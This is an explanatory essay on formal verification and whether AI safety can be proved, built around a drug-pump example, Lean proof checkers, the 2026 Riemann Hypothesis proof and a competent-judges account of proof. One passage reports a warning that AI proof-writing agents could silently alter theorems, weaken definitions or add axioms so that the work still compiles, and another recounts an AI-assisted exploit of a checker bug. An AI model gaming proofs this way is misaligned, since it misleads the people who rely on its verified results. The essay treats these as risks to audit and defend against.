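# Formal Verification of AI Safety When the Meaning of "Safe" Is Disputed

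## What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it on cryptographic code, compilers and other software in which a rare error would do serious damage. Some researchers now want to use it on AI systems, so that safety claims could rest on proofs as well as test results.

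Every formal verification result relates a system model to a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system and whatever it interacts with. The specification is a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what the system must or must not do. The result has the form "model M satisfies specification φ", written M ⊨ φ, and means that φ permits every behaviour that M allows.

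A small example has all the parts. A hospital pump feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein. A learned controller (a neural network trained on the records of earlier patients) reads the monitors and proposes an infusion rate r, in units an hour. Nobody can say in detail how the network arrives at r, so the engineers put a filter between the network and the pump. The filter passes on min(r, 4), the smaller of r and 4. In the model M, the controller may propose any number at any moment, and the pump runs at min(r, 4). The specification φ is that the rate never exceeds 4. The proof takes two lines:

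If r ≤ 4, then min(r, 4) = r, which is at most 4. If r > 4, then min(r, 4) = 4, which is at most 4.

Every number falls under one line or the other, so M satisfies φ. The network does not appear in the proof. The theorem would still hold if the engineers retrained the network or an attacker corrupted it, because M already lets r be anything. But the theorem applies to the real pump only if the pump behaves as M describes. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for the things that must be right but that the proof does not establish.

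### Every case the model allows

A tester could instead have run a million proposed rates through the filter and found that none came out above 4. This would be evidence, but a filter with a fault at exactly r = 7.31 would very probably pass the same test. Testing a larger program leaves an enormous number of possible inputs untested. *Why Lean?* (De Moura, 2026) presents a theorem about a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. An AI system rewrote the program in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and every input under 1,024³ bytes, about a billion. There are 256¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10²⁴⁰) possible inputs of just 100 bytes, far too many to test.

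The size limit is part of the theorem. In formal verification, "every case" always means every case that the model and the stated assumptions allow, so the proof does not cover an input over the limit.

Testing has the advantage of running the real program. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who ran a verified program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code. The tester did find two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover. One was in behaviour that nobody had specified, and the other was in the runtime, the supporting software on which Lean programs run.

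When a system fails its specification, a verification tool can often produce a counterexample. If the engineers had mistakenly written min(r, 5), the tool might return r = 4.5, and they would know what to fix. A verification attempt can also fail because the tool is too weak to find a proof that exists, which is less informative. A verification method is sound if it never reports success on a model that violates the specification, and complete if it reports success on every model that satisfies it.

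Soundness and completeness are each worthless alone, since a tool that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Practical tools generally keep soundness and give up some completeness, because a false "proved" on an infusion pump could kill someone, while a failure to prove something true can waste an engineer's afternoon. For example, if r is between 0 and 4, a tool that records only the range of each quantity computes that r − r is between −4 and 4. It treats the two occurrences of r as unrelated, so it cannot confirm that the difference is always 0.

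### How a proof checker works

Anyone can check the two lines about the pump, but proofs about large programs or deep mathematics can be too long for any person to read, and AI systems now write many of them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to help prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released roughly 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a traditional proof. A day later the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it, although nobody had read all of the code.

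That confidence depends on separating finding a proof from checking it. Finding a proof is hard, and people use a large and changing collection of tools to do it, including AI models. These tools may be buggy, and their output may even be deliberately misleading. But they must produce the proof as a fully explicit object in which a fixed rule permits each step. A much smaller program, the proof checker (which Lean's users call the kernel), accepts that object only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions.

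*Lean* (De Moura, 2026) gives a small example. A number n is defined as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd must supply a value for k and show that the equation holds. With k = 1 it does, since 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. With k = 2 the right-hand side is 5, so Lean rejects the proof, no matter who suggested that value or how good the argument for it sounded.

A 17-million-line proof is a long series of checks of this sort, and processing one that long takes a lot of computing power. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that an attempt to process Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But the length adds little to what a reader has to trust, because the same small checker handles every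 line. This principle is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, gives the aim as "not to abolish trust, but to concentrate it" in code and rules that people can inspect.

Concentrated trust can still fail, and in 2026 it did so in two instructive ways.

A checker establishes that a conclusion follows from the axioms in use, so a proof that depends on a bad axiom can't be trusted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marks with its usual check marks. The proof uses a function that extracts part of a string. For one extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, while its compiled version gives the whole string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals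 a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on an extra axiom that compiled code computes what its definition says, which Lean shows beside the three standard axioms when asked to list the axioms the proof uses.

The other failure was in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a bug that could let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of False, and hence of anything. A few days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited the bug. According to the postmortem excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report.

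The usual remedy is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. This works well against accidents but less well against an author, human or machine, who is looking for flaws in the checkers. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the July bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

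The Lean community's joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), lists several checkers. If set theory is sound, formal proofs about two of these checkers guarantee that neither will ever accept a false proof. This still requires trusting things such as set theory and the computers, but there is little reason to worry about that. For a well-checked proof, the more serious doubts are about the statement being proved.

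### Verification and validation

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. It describes increasingly strict checks of a proof's validity, but even the strictest leaves some assumptions in place, including that the statement was written down without error.

Such errors are easy to make. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Someone would soon notice this error, because no honest proof of a false statement will pass Lean's check. But a statement that is true but weaker than its author meant can be proved, so the mistake is harder to notice. In October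 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code, and by Xena's count the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. The specification in the zlib theorem requires that decompressing compressed data return the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would meet this requirement without saving any space. The proof would be valid, but the specification leaves out the reduction in size that people want from compression.

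A proof checker cannot supply the missing judgement, because it has only the statement to work with. AI systems may come to draft specifications as well as proofs, but de Moura writes that reading the formal statement and confirming that it is what one meant "remains the human job". That job can be large. A recent machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra famous for the length of its proof, rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The Riemann Hypothesis was in a much better position, because experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted its formal statement in Lean's standard mathematical library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

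Validation could succeed there because number theorists agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis is, so a formal version of it could be checked for mistakes against the agreed statement.

### Safety properties and safe systems

The word "safe" is less settled, and computer science has added to the confusion by giving it a technical sense. A run of a system can be modeled as an endless sequence of states, one for each tick of a clock. A property is the set of runs that count as acceptable. A safety property is one that, if a run violates it, is violated by some finite tick, and no continuation can repair the violation. "The rate never exceeds 4" is a safety property because a single reading of 4.1 violates it, whatever happens afterward. A liveness property is one that no finite stretch of a run can violate, because some continuation would always satisfy it. "The pump eventually delivers a dose"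 is a liveness property because, however long the patient has waited, the dose might still come at the next tick.

Safety usually means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. Here "bad" means whatever the specification forbids, whether or not it is morally or medically bad. "The display never turns blue" is a safety property, and so is "the pump never delivers anything", even though that would harm a patient who needs the drug after surgery. Adding a deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property, a distinction everyday speech does not make. "The dose eventually arrives" is a liveness property, but "the dose arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, because it has definitely been violated once ten minutes pass without a dose. The term "safety property" therefore describes the logical form of what engineers have proved,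 and such a proof does not by itself establish that the system is safe in the sense a patient would care about.

### Two clinicians and one proof

Two clinicians review the pump. Clinician A worries about overdose and calls the pump safe if the rate never exceeds 4. Clinician B accepts that limit but thinks leaving a patient in agony is also a harm, so B adds the requirement that a patient in pain receive at least n, the rate they need.

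The two-line proof establishes everything A asked for, but not B's requirement. Suppose a patient in pain has n = 3. If the controller proposes 3.5, the filter passes on 3.5, and B's requirement holds. If the controller proposes 1, the filter passes on 1, and the patient gets a third of what they need. The theorem is true in both cases, so B cannot use it to determine which will occur. (If a patient needed more than 4, B's two demands would conflict, which is a separate difficulty.) To prove B's requirement as well, the engineers would need to know something about the controller, which the first proof did not require.

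The technical vocabulary does not settle the clinicians' disagreement either. B's extra demand, that a patient in pain receives at least n at every tick, is also a safety property, since one tick of pain at too low a rate violates it. Both clinicians therefore have precise specifications that count as safety properties in the logical sense. They can agree on every line of the proof and on the filter's output for every input, and A will still call the pump safe while B will not.

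A hospital might settle this dispute about a pump in a meeting. With AI systems, more people disagree and the specifications are much harder to write, but in both cases there is a proof that M satisfies φ, and informed people dispute whether φ captures safety. What does the proof establish when they disagree?

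## When an argument counts as a proof

Both clinicians would agree that the engineers proved something about the pump, but whether they proved it safe depends partly on what "proof" means. The word has three senses that are easily confused. A proof may be a derivation that a checker accepts, an argument that a community of experts accepts, or a valid argument (one whose conclusion follows from its premises) whose premises no competent judge seriously disputes. Most textbook proofs are proofs in all three senses, so mathematicians rarely have to say which they mean, but the difference matters a great deal for claims about safety.

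### Derivations and expert acceptance

For most of history, mathematicians had only each other to check their work. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Experts had treated the argument as a proof, but no sound checker could have accepted it, because one step doesn't follow. Something similar happened more briefly with Fermat's Last Theorem. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recalls that an audience applauded Andrew Wiles's proof in 1993 before a reviewer found a serious flaw, which Wiles took another year to repair.

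Experts also judge arguments by cues other than logic. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that bad writing used to reveal bad mathematicians, but that AI "has broken that signal" because its faulty arguments can look as polished as its good ones.

Some influential computer scientists still defended expert acceptance over machine checking as the test of a proof. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using it in other proofs, and that this process tends to expose mistakes. They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to treat them this way, so formal verification could not earn the confidence mathematicians have in theorems.

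This is a good argument against a proof that nobody reads and that only one obscure tool has checked. It is weaker today because people can scrutinize the checkers and the statement of the theorem, and leave the long middle part to the machine. Sometimes that works better than reading the proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts the history of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and after four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales then set out to have a machine check the whole argument, and finished in 2014. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

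De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also raised a problem that proof checkers have not solved. People's requirements for a program start as informal ideas, so the step from those ideas to a formal specification must also be informal. Nobody can derive the specification from the ideas, so people have to judge whether it is right.

### Competent judges and serious disputes

The third sense of "proof" concerns that kind of judgement: an argument proves its conclusion if the conclusion follows from the premises and no competent judge seriously disputes any of them. Which arguments qualify depends largely on how one reads "competent", "seriously" and "disputes".

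A competent judge has the knowledge and impartiality needed to assess a given premise. A person can be competent to judge one premise but not another. For example, a pharmacologist may know whether 4 units an hour is a toxic dose without knowing whether a piece of code computes min(r, 4). A judge is impartial if they do not stand to gain from the answer, or can be relied on to set the gain aside. Who is competent should be settled before anyone asks what they think of the premise, because otherwise someone defending the premise could win by disqualifying everyone who rejects it.

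A judge seriously disputes a premise if they have examined the case for it, still reject it or withhold belief, and can give a reason that other competent judges recognise as bearing on its truth. The other judges need not find the reason persuasive. If the reason had to be correct, the standard would amount to requiring true premises, and the parties would again have to settle which premises are true. The condition excludes misreadings that an explanation would clear up. It also excludes general scepticism, such as the thought that all our memories might be false, because that counts equally against every premise.

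A premise also counts as disputed, and so fails, if competent judges would seriously dispute it on examining it, even if nobody has done so yet. Otherwise, an argument that its author never showed anyone would count as a proof. Applying the standard to a new argument therefore involves some guesswork. If a judge doubts a step of the argument rather than a premise, one can write the step as an extra premise, "if the earlier lines are true, so is this one", and ask whether anyone competent disputes it.

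In the pump example, clinician A argues that the rate never exceeds 4, that a pump whose rate never exceeds 4 is safe, and hence that this pump is safe. Clinician B knows the medicine, has no stake in the answer, and has listened to A's full argument, but rejects the second claim because untreated pain is also a harm. A disagrees with this reason but can see why it matters. B's dispute is therefore serious, and by this standard A has not proved that the pump is safe.

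### Earlier tests of agreement

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick set four conditions for treating a proposition as self-evident. Its terms must be clear, it must survive careful reflection, it must be consistent with other propositions treated as self-evident, and experts must agree on it. He required agreement because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If one of them has no more reason to suspect the other's mind than their own, Sidgwick thought they should suspend judgment, at least for the time being.

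This is probably the best argument for letting a dispute count against a premise. It relies on a symmetry between the two people, so a dispute should not count if there is independent reason to think that the other person is confused, ignorant or bribed.

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), John Rawls described competent judges as people of ordinary intelligence who know what an intelligent person can be expected to know about the world, look for reasons on both sides, and have a sympathetic understanding of the interests in conflict. He wanted moral principles that would explain the judgements such people make when they have nothing to fear or gain. He was not offering a theory of proof, but the competent-judges standard must define its judges as he did, by traits that help a person find things out, without mentioning any verdict the person must reach.

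Peter van Inwagen proposed the most similar test in *The Problem of Evil* (2006). He imagines a debate before an audience of ideal agnostics, who are intelligent, patient and neutral on the question. A philosophical argument succeeds if it could convince this audience of its conclusion even with an ideal opponent answering every point. Van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion would pass.

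Van Inwagen's test is more lenient in one way. The opponent can speak, but only the audience's judgment counts, so an argument can succeed even if an able opponent still rejects a premise. Under the competent-judges standard, that opponent's rejection would make the argument fail. Someone who finds this too strict could use van Inwagen's test instead, but it would not obviously help Clinician A, because neutral listeners who heard A and B debate whether untreated pain is a failure of safety might well stay neutral.

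### Three cases from mathematics

The standard should give sensible answers in mathematics, where proof is most central. The hardest case is the intuitionists, a school founded by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. They reject, as a general principle, the law of excluded middle, which holds that for every statement P, either P or its negation is true. Intuitionists think that asserting this of a statement requires a way to establish one of the two. They know the mathematics, gain nothing from the dispute, and have reasons that other logicians take seriously. Excluded middle is therefore a seriously disputed premise, and a great deal of ordinary mathematics relies on it.

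Stating the conclusion more carefully avoids this result without unfairly declaring intuitionists incompetent. An intuitionist can run a checker and agree that a theorem *follows from* the classical axioms, so that conditional claim counts as proved under the standard. Mathematicians who accept the axioms can then assert the theorem itself, usually without mentioning the condition.

Clinician A can do the same thing by saying, "If keeping the rate at or below 4 is enough for safety, this pump is safe." Clinician B can accept this statement. But to decide whether to connect the pump to a patient, the hospital needs to know whether keeping the rate at or below 4 is in fact enough for safety.

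The four-colour theorem is an easier case. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a large number of small cases and had a computer check them. Their argument depended on the premise that the programs had worked correctly. A careful mathematician with no practical way to confirm this had a reason to withhold belief, although nobody had shown that any case was wrong. According to Live Science, confidence grew gradually, and a simpler proof, still with computer help, brought acceptance close to universal. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a small checker could verify. By the competent-judges standard, an argument can become a proof as people learn more about its premises. This sounds much less odd if one thinks of a proof as something that entitles people to treat a question as closed, rather than as a timeless object.

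A dispute about one step of a proof has been harder to settle. The abc conjecture is, roughly, that when whole numbers a and b have no common factor and c is their sum, the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b and c is seldom much smaller than c. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a very long proof based on his own theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in 2018 and reported that a crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified and misunderstood his theory. A journal run by his own institute published the proof in 2021, but most specialists elsewhere still did not consider the matter settled.

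If a proof is whatever a community of experts accepts, whether Mochizuki proved the abc conjecture depends on which community one asks. The competent-judges standard gives a clearer answer. Scholze and Stix had the knowledge, studied the argument and identified the step they rejected, so on that record Mochizuki had not proved the conjecture, even if he was right. A derivation that a proof checker accepted could end this dispute, because the two sides agree on what the conjecture states and disagree about whether it follows. A checker would not have helped if they had disagreed about which statement to prove.

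### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is nearly the reverse of the abc case. It began as a derivation, with no readable argument for experts to accept or reject, and much of the discussion since has been about whether a derivation alone is enough to count as a proof.

Nobody seriously disputes the premise that the formal statement matches the famous conjecture, because experts had vetted it beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, more than a year and a half before the announcement, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to fit his proof. The statement is also short, and Xataka reports that the definition fits on one line, given the rest of the library. By contrast, Xena describes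 a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Readers of a proof of that statement would have to check much more before they knew what had been proved.

People then checked the derivation by running software rather than by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within about a day and obtained the same exported proof. The checkers ran on that export, which contains no executable code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. According to Xataka, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran his own checks, put the chance of something being wrong at about zero.

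On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two shorter versions of the code, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts at about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new code takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. But no mathematician had read the new version in full when it came out. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of the ideas for human readers. Techno-Science reports that his second draft was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. As of 30 November, nobody had substantiated a basic error or completed a full independent human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

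Checkers have accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that almost nobody understands. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 4 December the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that the journey to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he wrote without AI.

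Alpöge's code is plainly a derivation that checkers accept. Whether it counts as a proof also depends on expert acceptance, which is harder to assess because experts want two things from proofs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared values, describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and also imparting understanding. Experts already have the certainty but have only begun to understand the proof, and the sharper criticisms are about this lack of understanding. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who doesn't think the result is mathematics at all and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. Since the helicopter in her comparison does reach the top, Cheng is criticizing the value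 of the proof rather than any of its premises.

So the code passes the competent-judges standard, though intuitionists will accept only the conditional version. ITHome's list of the axioms behind the shortened proof includes a form of the axiom of choice from which Lean derives excluded middle. An outsider can rely on the seventeen million unread lines because doing so requires very few assumptions, and the people best placed to object to those assumptions have examined them and found nothing wrong.

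On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions. Root.cz reports that the new code compiles but uses three extra axioms in place of theorems from the literature, and that someone still has to confirm that the axioms state those theorems correctly. Until someone does, a checker's approval shows only that the extension follows from axioms that may misstate the theorems.

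### The central argument

The competent-judges standard leads to an argument that nobody can at present prove a general-purpose AI system safe:

1. An argument proves its conclusion only if no competent judge seriously disputes any of its premises.
2. Any proof that a system is safe uses an adequacy premise, which is the claim that whatever satisfies the specification is safe in the sense people care about.
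3. For general-purpose AI, competent judges seriously dispute the adequacy premise.
4. So no proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe is now available.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. It is compatible with such a system being safe, with excellent evidence of its safety, and with judges one day agreeing on a specification. Premise 2 depends on what it takes to connect a theorem to a working machine, and premise 3 depends on how experts disagree about specifications. Premise 1 is about what a proof is.

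To see how the argument works, let S be a real system, and let M and φ be its model and specification. A proof that S is safe might go like this:

(a) M satisfies φ.

(b) S behaves as M describes.

(c) Whatever satisfies φ is safe.

Therefore S is safe.

The first two lines, (a) and (b), are enough to establish that S satisfies φ. For the pump, (a) is the two-line proof about min(r, 4), and engineers can test (b) by opening the pump and measuring its flow, repeating the measurement if they disagree. No competent judge need have a serious objection after that, so "S satisfies φ" can be proved even by the demanding standard of premise 1. But "S is safe" also needs (c), which Clinician B rejects. More computing power or another independent checker would not address B's objection, because it would strengthen (a), which B never doubted.

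An engineer might try to get rid of (c) by defining "safe" in Lean as "the rate never exceeds 4". The checker will then accept a theorem named pump_is_safe. B will accept it too, but will add that this isn't what "safe" means on the ward. The adequacy premise is now in the definition, where readers are more likely to miss it.

A formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need a premise of the same kind, that the statement in Mathlib is the one Riemann conjectured. Safety proofs, like other formal proofs, have a gap between the formal statement and what people wanted to know, but informed people disagree more about whether a given statement of safety closes it.

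### Should a dispute defeat a proof?

A proof needs premises that people can rely on without already accepting the conclusion. The simplest way to reject premise 1 is to define a proof as any valid argument with true premises, whoever disputes them, but that definition is too broad. The argument "S is safe, therefore S is safe" is valid, and a checker would accept the inference. If S is safe, the premise is also true. Yet nobody would say the argument proves anything, because a person who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise for the same reasons. Requiring that competent judges not dispute the premises is a natural way to spell out what a proof needs, though perhaps not the only one.

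Competent judges can all accept something false, as Kempe's contemporaries did, so their agreement does not guarantee a true conclusion. This does little to weaken the central argument, because Premise 1 makes the absence of serious dispute necessary for a proof but not sufficient. Requiring the premises to be true as well would make proofs even rarer.

Competent judges may also dispute something true, which is more troubling. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, had the staff of his maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among the mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. He argued that doctors had been carrying deadly matter from the autopsy room, but many leading physicians rejected this explanation for years. Under premise 1 he had not proved it, so it seems that stubborn judges can keep a true claim from counting as proved.

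Some of the objectors were probably just stubborn, and their objections don't count. Others had reasons, including that Semmelweis could not say what the deadly matter was or how it worked. It seems that he had strong evidence, that he was justified in believing his explanation, and that other hospitals should have copied him. All of this can be true even if he had no proof. The example therefore shows that premise 1 would be a bad rule for deciding what to believe or whether to act. It is more plausible as a rule about what one may present to other people as settled. A company or laboratory that announced it had proved its AI system safe would be presenting the system's safety as settled.

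If a dispute can defeat a proof, people can profit from creating disputes. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Hired doubters fail the test of impartiality, and they often fail to give a reason that other experts recognise. It is harder to deal with a company that finds researchers whose doubts are sincere and funds their work, so that honest dissent gets more attention than it deserves. A developer can likewise promote agreement by employing the experts most likely to approve its specification. Impartial judges of AI systems may be scarce in any case, since many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them.

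The standard cannot prevent any of this, but it directs attention to the reasons rather than to how many people hold each view. If a rival manufacturer turned out to have paid Clinician B, that would be a good reason to discount B's testimony about the pump. But untreated pain would still be bad for patients, and an unpaid clinician could make the same objection.

 

The weakest part of this standard is the choice of judges. Toxicologists asked about the pump might side with A, and pain specialists with B. For a factual premise, such as whether 4 units an hour can stop a patient's breathing, we can identify competent judges fairly well by their training and experience. What qualifies someone to judge whether leaving a patient in pain is a failure of *safety* is much less clear, and patients seem to have as good a claim as doctors. Rawls's traits exclude some people, but many people who have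 those traits still disagree.

A single serious dispute is enough to leave a claim unproved, so enlarging the panel can never turn an unproved claim into a proved one. Only leaving people out can do that, so whoever wants to announce a proof has to justify the exclusions. Asking whether each side considers the other competent, as A and B do, often avoids an argument about the panel. If they do, nobody can blame the dispute on a biased choice of judges. If they don't, the standard may give no definite answer. A hospital or a regulator can still appoint a panel and act on its decision, but that decision doesn't establish who was right.

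The standard mostly excludes conclusions that depend on contested values or definitions, and people make sensible decisions about those every day without a proof. Van Inwagen more or less accepted that almost nothing in philosophy meets the standard. In mathematics it excludes little, because people can fall back on conditional claims, and most of them accept the conditions. Many practical conclusions also meet it. An engineer can argue from the measured strength of steel and the laws of mechanics that a gas cylinder will not burst below a stated pressure. No competent judge seriously disputes those premises, and nobody disputes that the pressure limit is there to prevent bursting.

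Someone who still finds premise 1 too strict can replace "proof" in the central argument with "argument from premises that informed people share". Premise 1 then becomes true almost by definition, and the conclusion becomes that nobody can now argue from shared premises that a general-purpose AI system is safe. That conclusion would still matter to anyone hoping that mathematics could end the debate. Whether it is true depends on which premises such an argument has to use.

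## The premises behind a proof about a working system

The argument from a theorem to the safety of a real system S makes three claims: (a) M satisfies φ, (b) S behaves as M describes, and (c) whatever satisfies φ is safe. These claims depend on at least five premises, which different people could dispute for different reasons. For the hospital pump, the premises are as follows.

| Premise | In the pump example | Who could dispute it | What would settle it |
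|---|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound and its axioms are acceptable | The two-line proof follows from ordinary arithmetic | Someone who finds a bug in the checker or rejects an axiom | Running other checkers and listing the axioms the proof uses |
| The machine behaves as the model describes | The motor really delivers min(r, 4) | An engineer who measures a different flow | Measuring real pumps, including old and worn ones |
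| The surroundings and any adversaries stay within the assumptions | Nobody bypasses the filter, and the bag holds the drug at the expected strength | A nurse who has seen bags mixed up, or a security researcher | Incident records and attempted attacks, though neither can rule out a new kind of attack |
| The formula means what its readers think it means | The 4 is in units an hour and not millilitres an hour | Anyone who can read the formal language | Working through examples, or having a second team formalise the same requirement |
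| Whatever satisfies the specification is safe (the adequacy premise) | A pump whose rate never exceeds 4 is safe | Clinician B | An overlooked harm, if both sides agree that it is a harm; otherwise perhaps nothing |

The premise about the checker supports (a), the premises about the machine and its surroundings make up (b), and the adequacy premise is (c). The premise about the formula's meaning is easy to forget because it is not listed separately. People usually judge (c) by reading an English translation of φ. If the translation and the formula differ, they have judged a different specification from the one the engineers used.

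The surroundings need their own row because a proof can describe a machine perfectly and still leave out how people use it. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a software library, which runs only when another program calls it. A proof about a library therefore needs a calling program in its model, and one automated pipeline borrowed the small programs that testers already used. The borrowed program opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. The pipeline can prove that this does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. But any program that reads twice from the same open file makes the library read memory it should not access. The pipeline has found hundreds of bugs in other libraries, but here its model of the library's users was too narrow.

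When an AI system writes the proof, it can also change the meaning of the theorem. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes AI agents that write proofs about whether a computer's tasks will meet their deadlines. It warns that an agent could silently alter the theorem, weaken a definition or add an unproven axiom, and that the result might still compile. ProsaBuddy's developers therefore audit each proof in a separate process to confirm that the statement is unchanged, but they have not formally verified the audit itself.

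### Fetzer's argument

The premise about the machine was once the subject of a bitter argument. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer claimed that program verification could never be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, and that its success was "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it by deduction.
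2. A program running on a computer is a physical process, in which some events cause others.
3. People learn how physical processes behave by observing them, and observation never makes the next case certain.
4. So no deductive proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer thought people missed this because they use the word "program" for both the abstract object and the physical process. He was criticizing a view held by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program in any given environment could in principle be deduced from its text.

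Hardware does sometimes fail in the way Fetzer had in mind. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines silently computed wrong answers. A proof that a program adds correctly does not guarantee correct sums when the program runs on one of those cores.

Ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, which called his article "not a serious scientific analysis". They mainly argued that he had invented a goal for the field, since nobody verifying programs was trying to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that if his critics agreed the view was wrong, they had no reason to object when he criticised it.

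*Fetzer*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, offers a cleverer reply to the claim that no proof can verify a physical system. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the rate either exceeds 4 or does not exceed 4", one can prove in a single step that the physical pump satisfies it. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that rules nothing out. To prove that the pump satisfies a specification that rules something out, such as a rate above 4, one needs a premise about what this pump does.

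Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the reply closest to what engineers do. People who verify a secure system typically assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption. Paulson says every such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a proof. Cryptographers can spend years trying to break the encryption, and engineers can test the chips.

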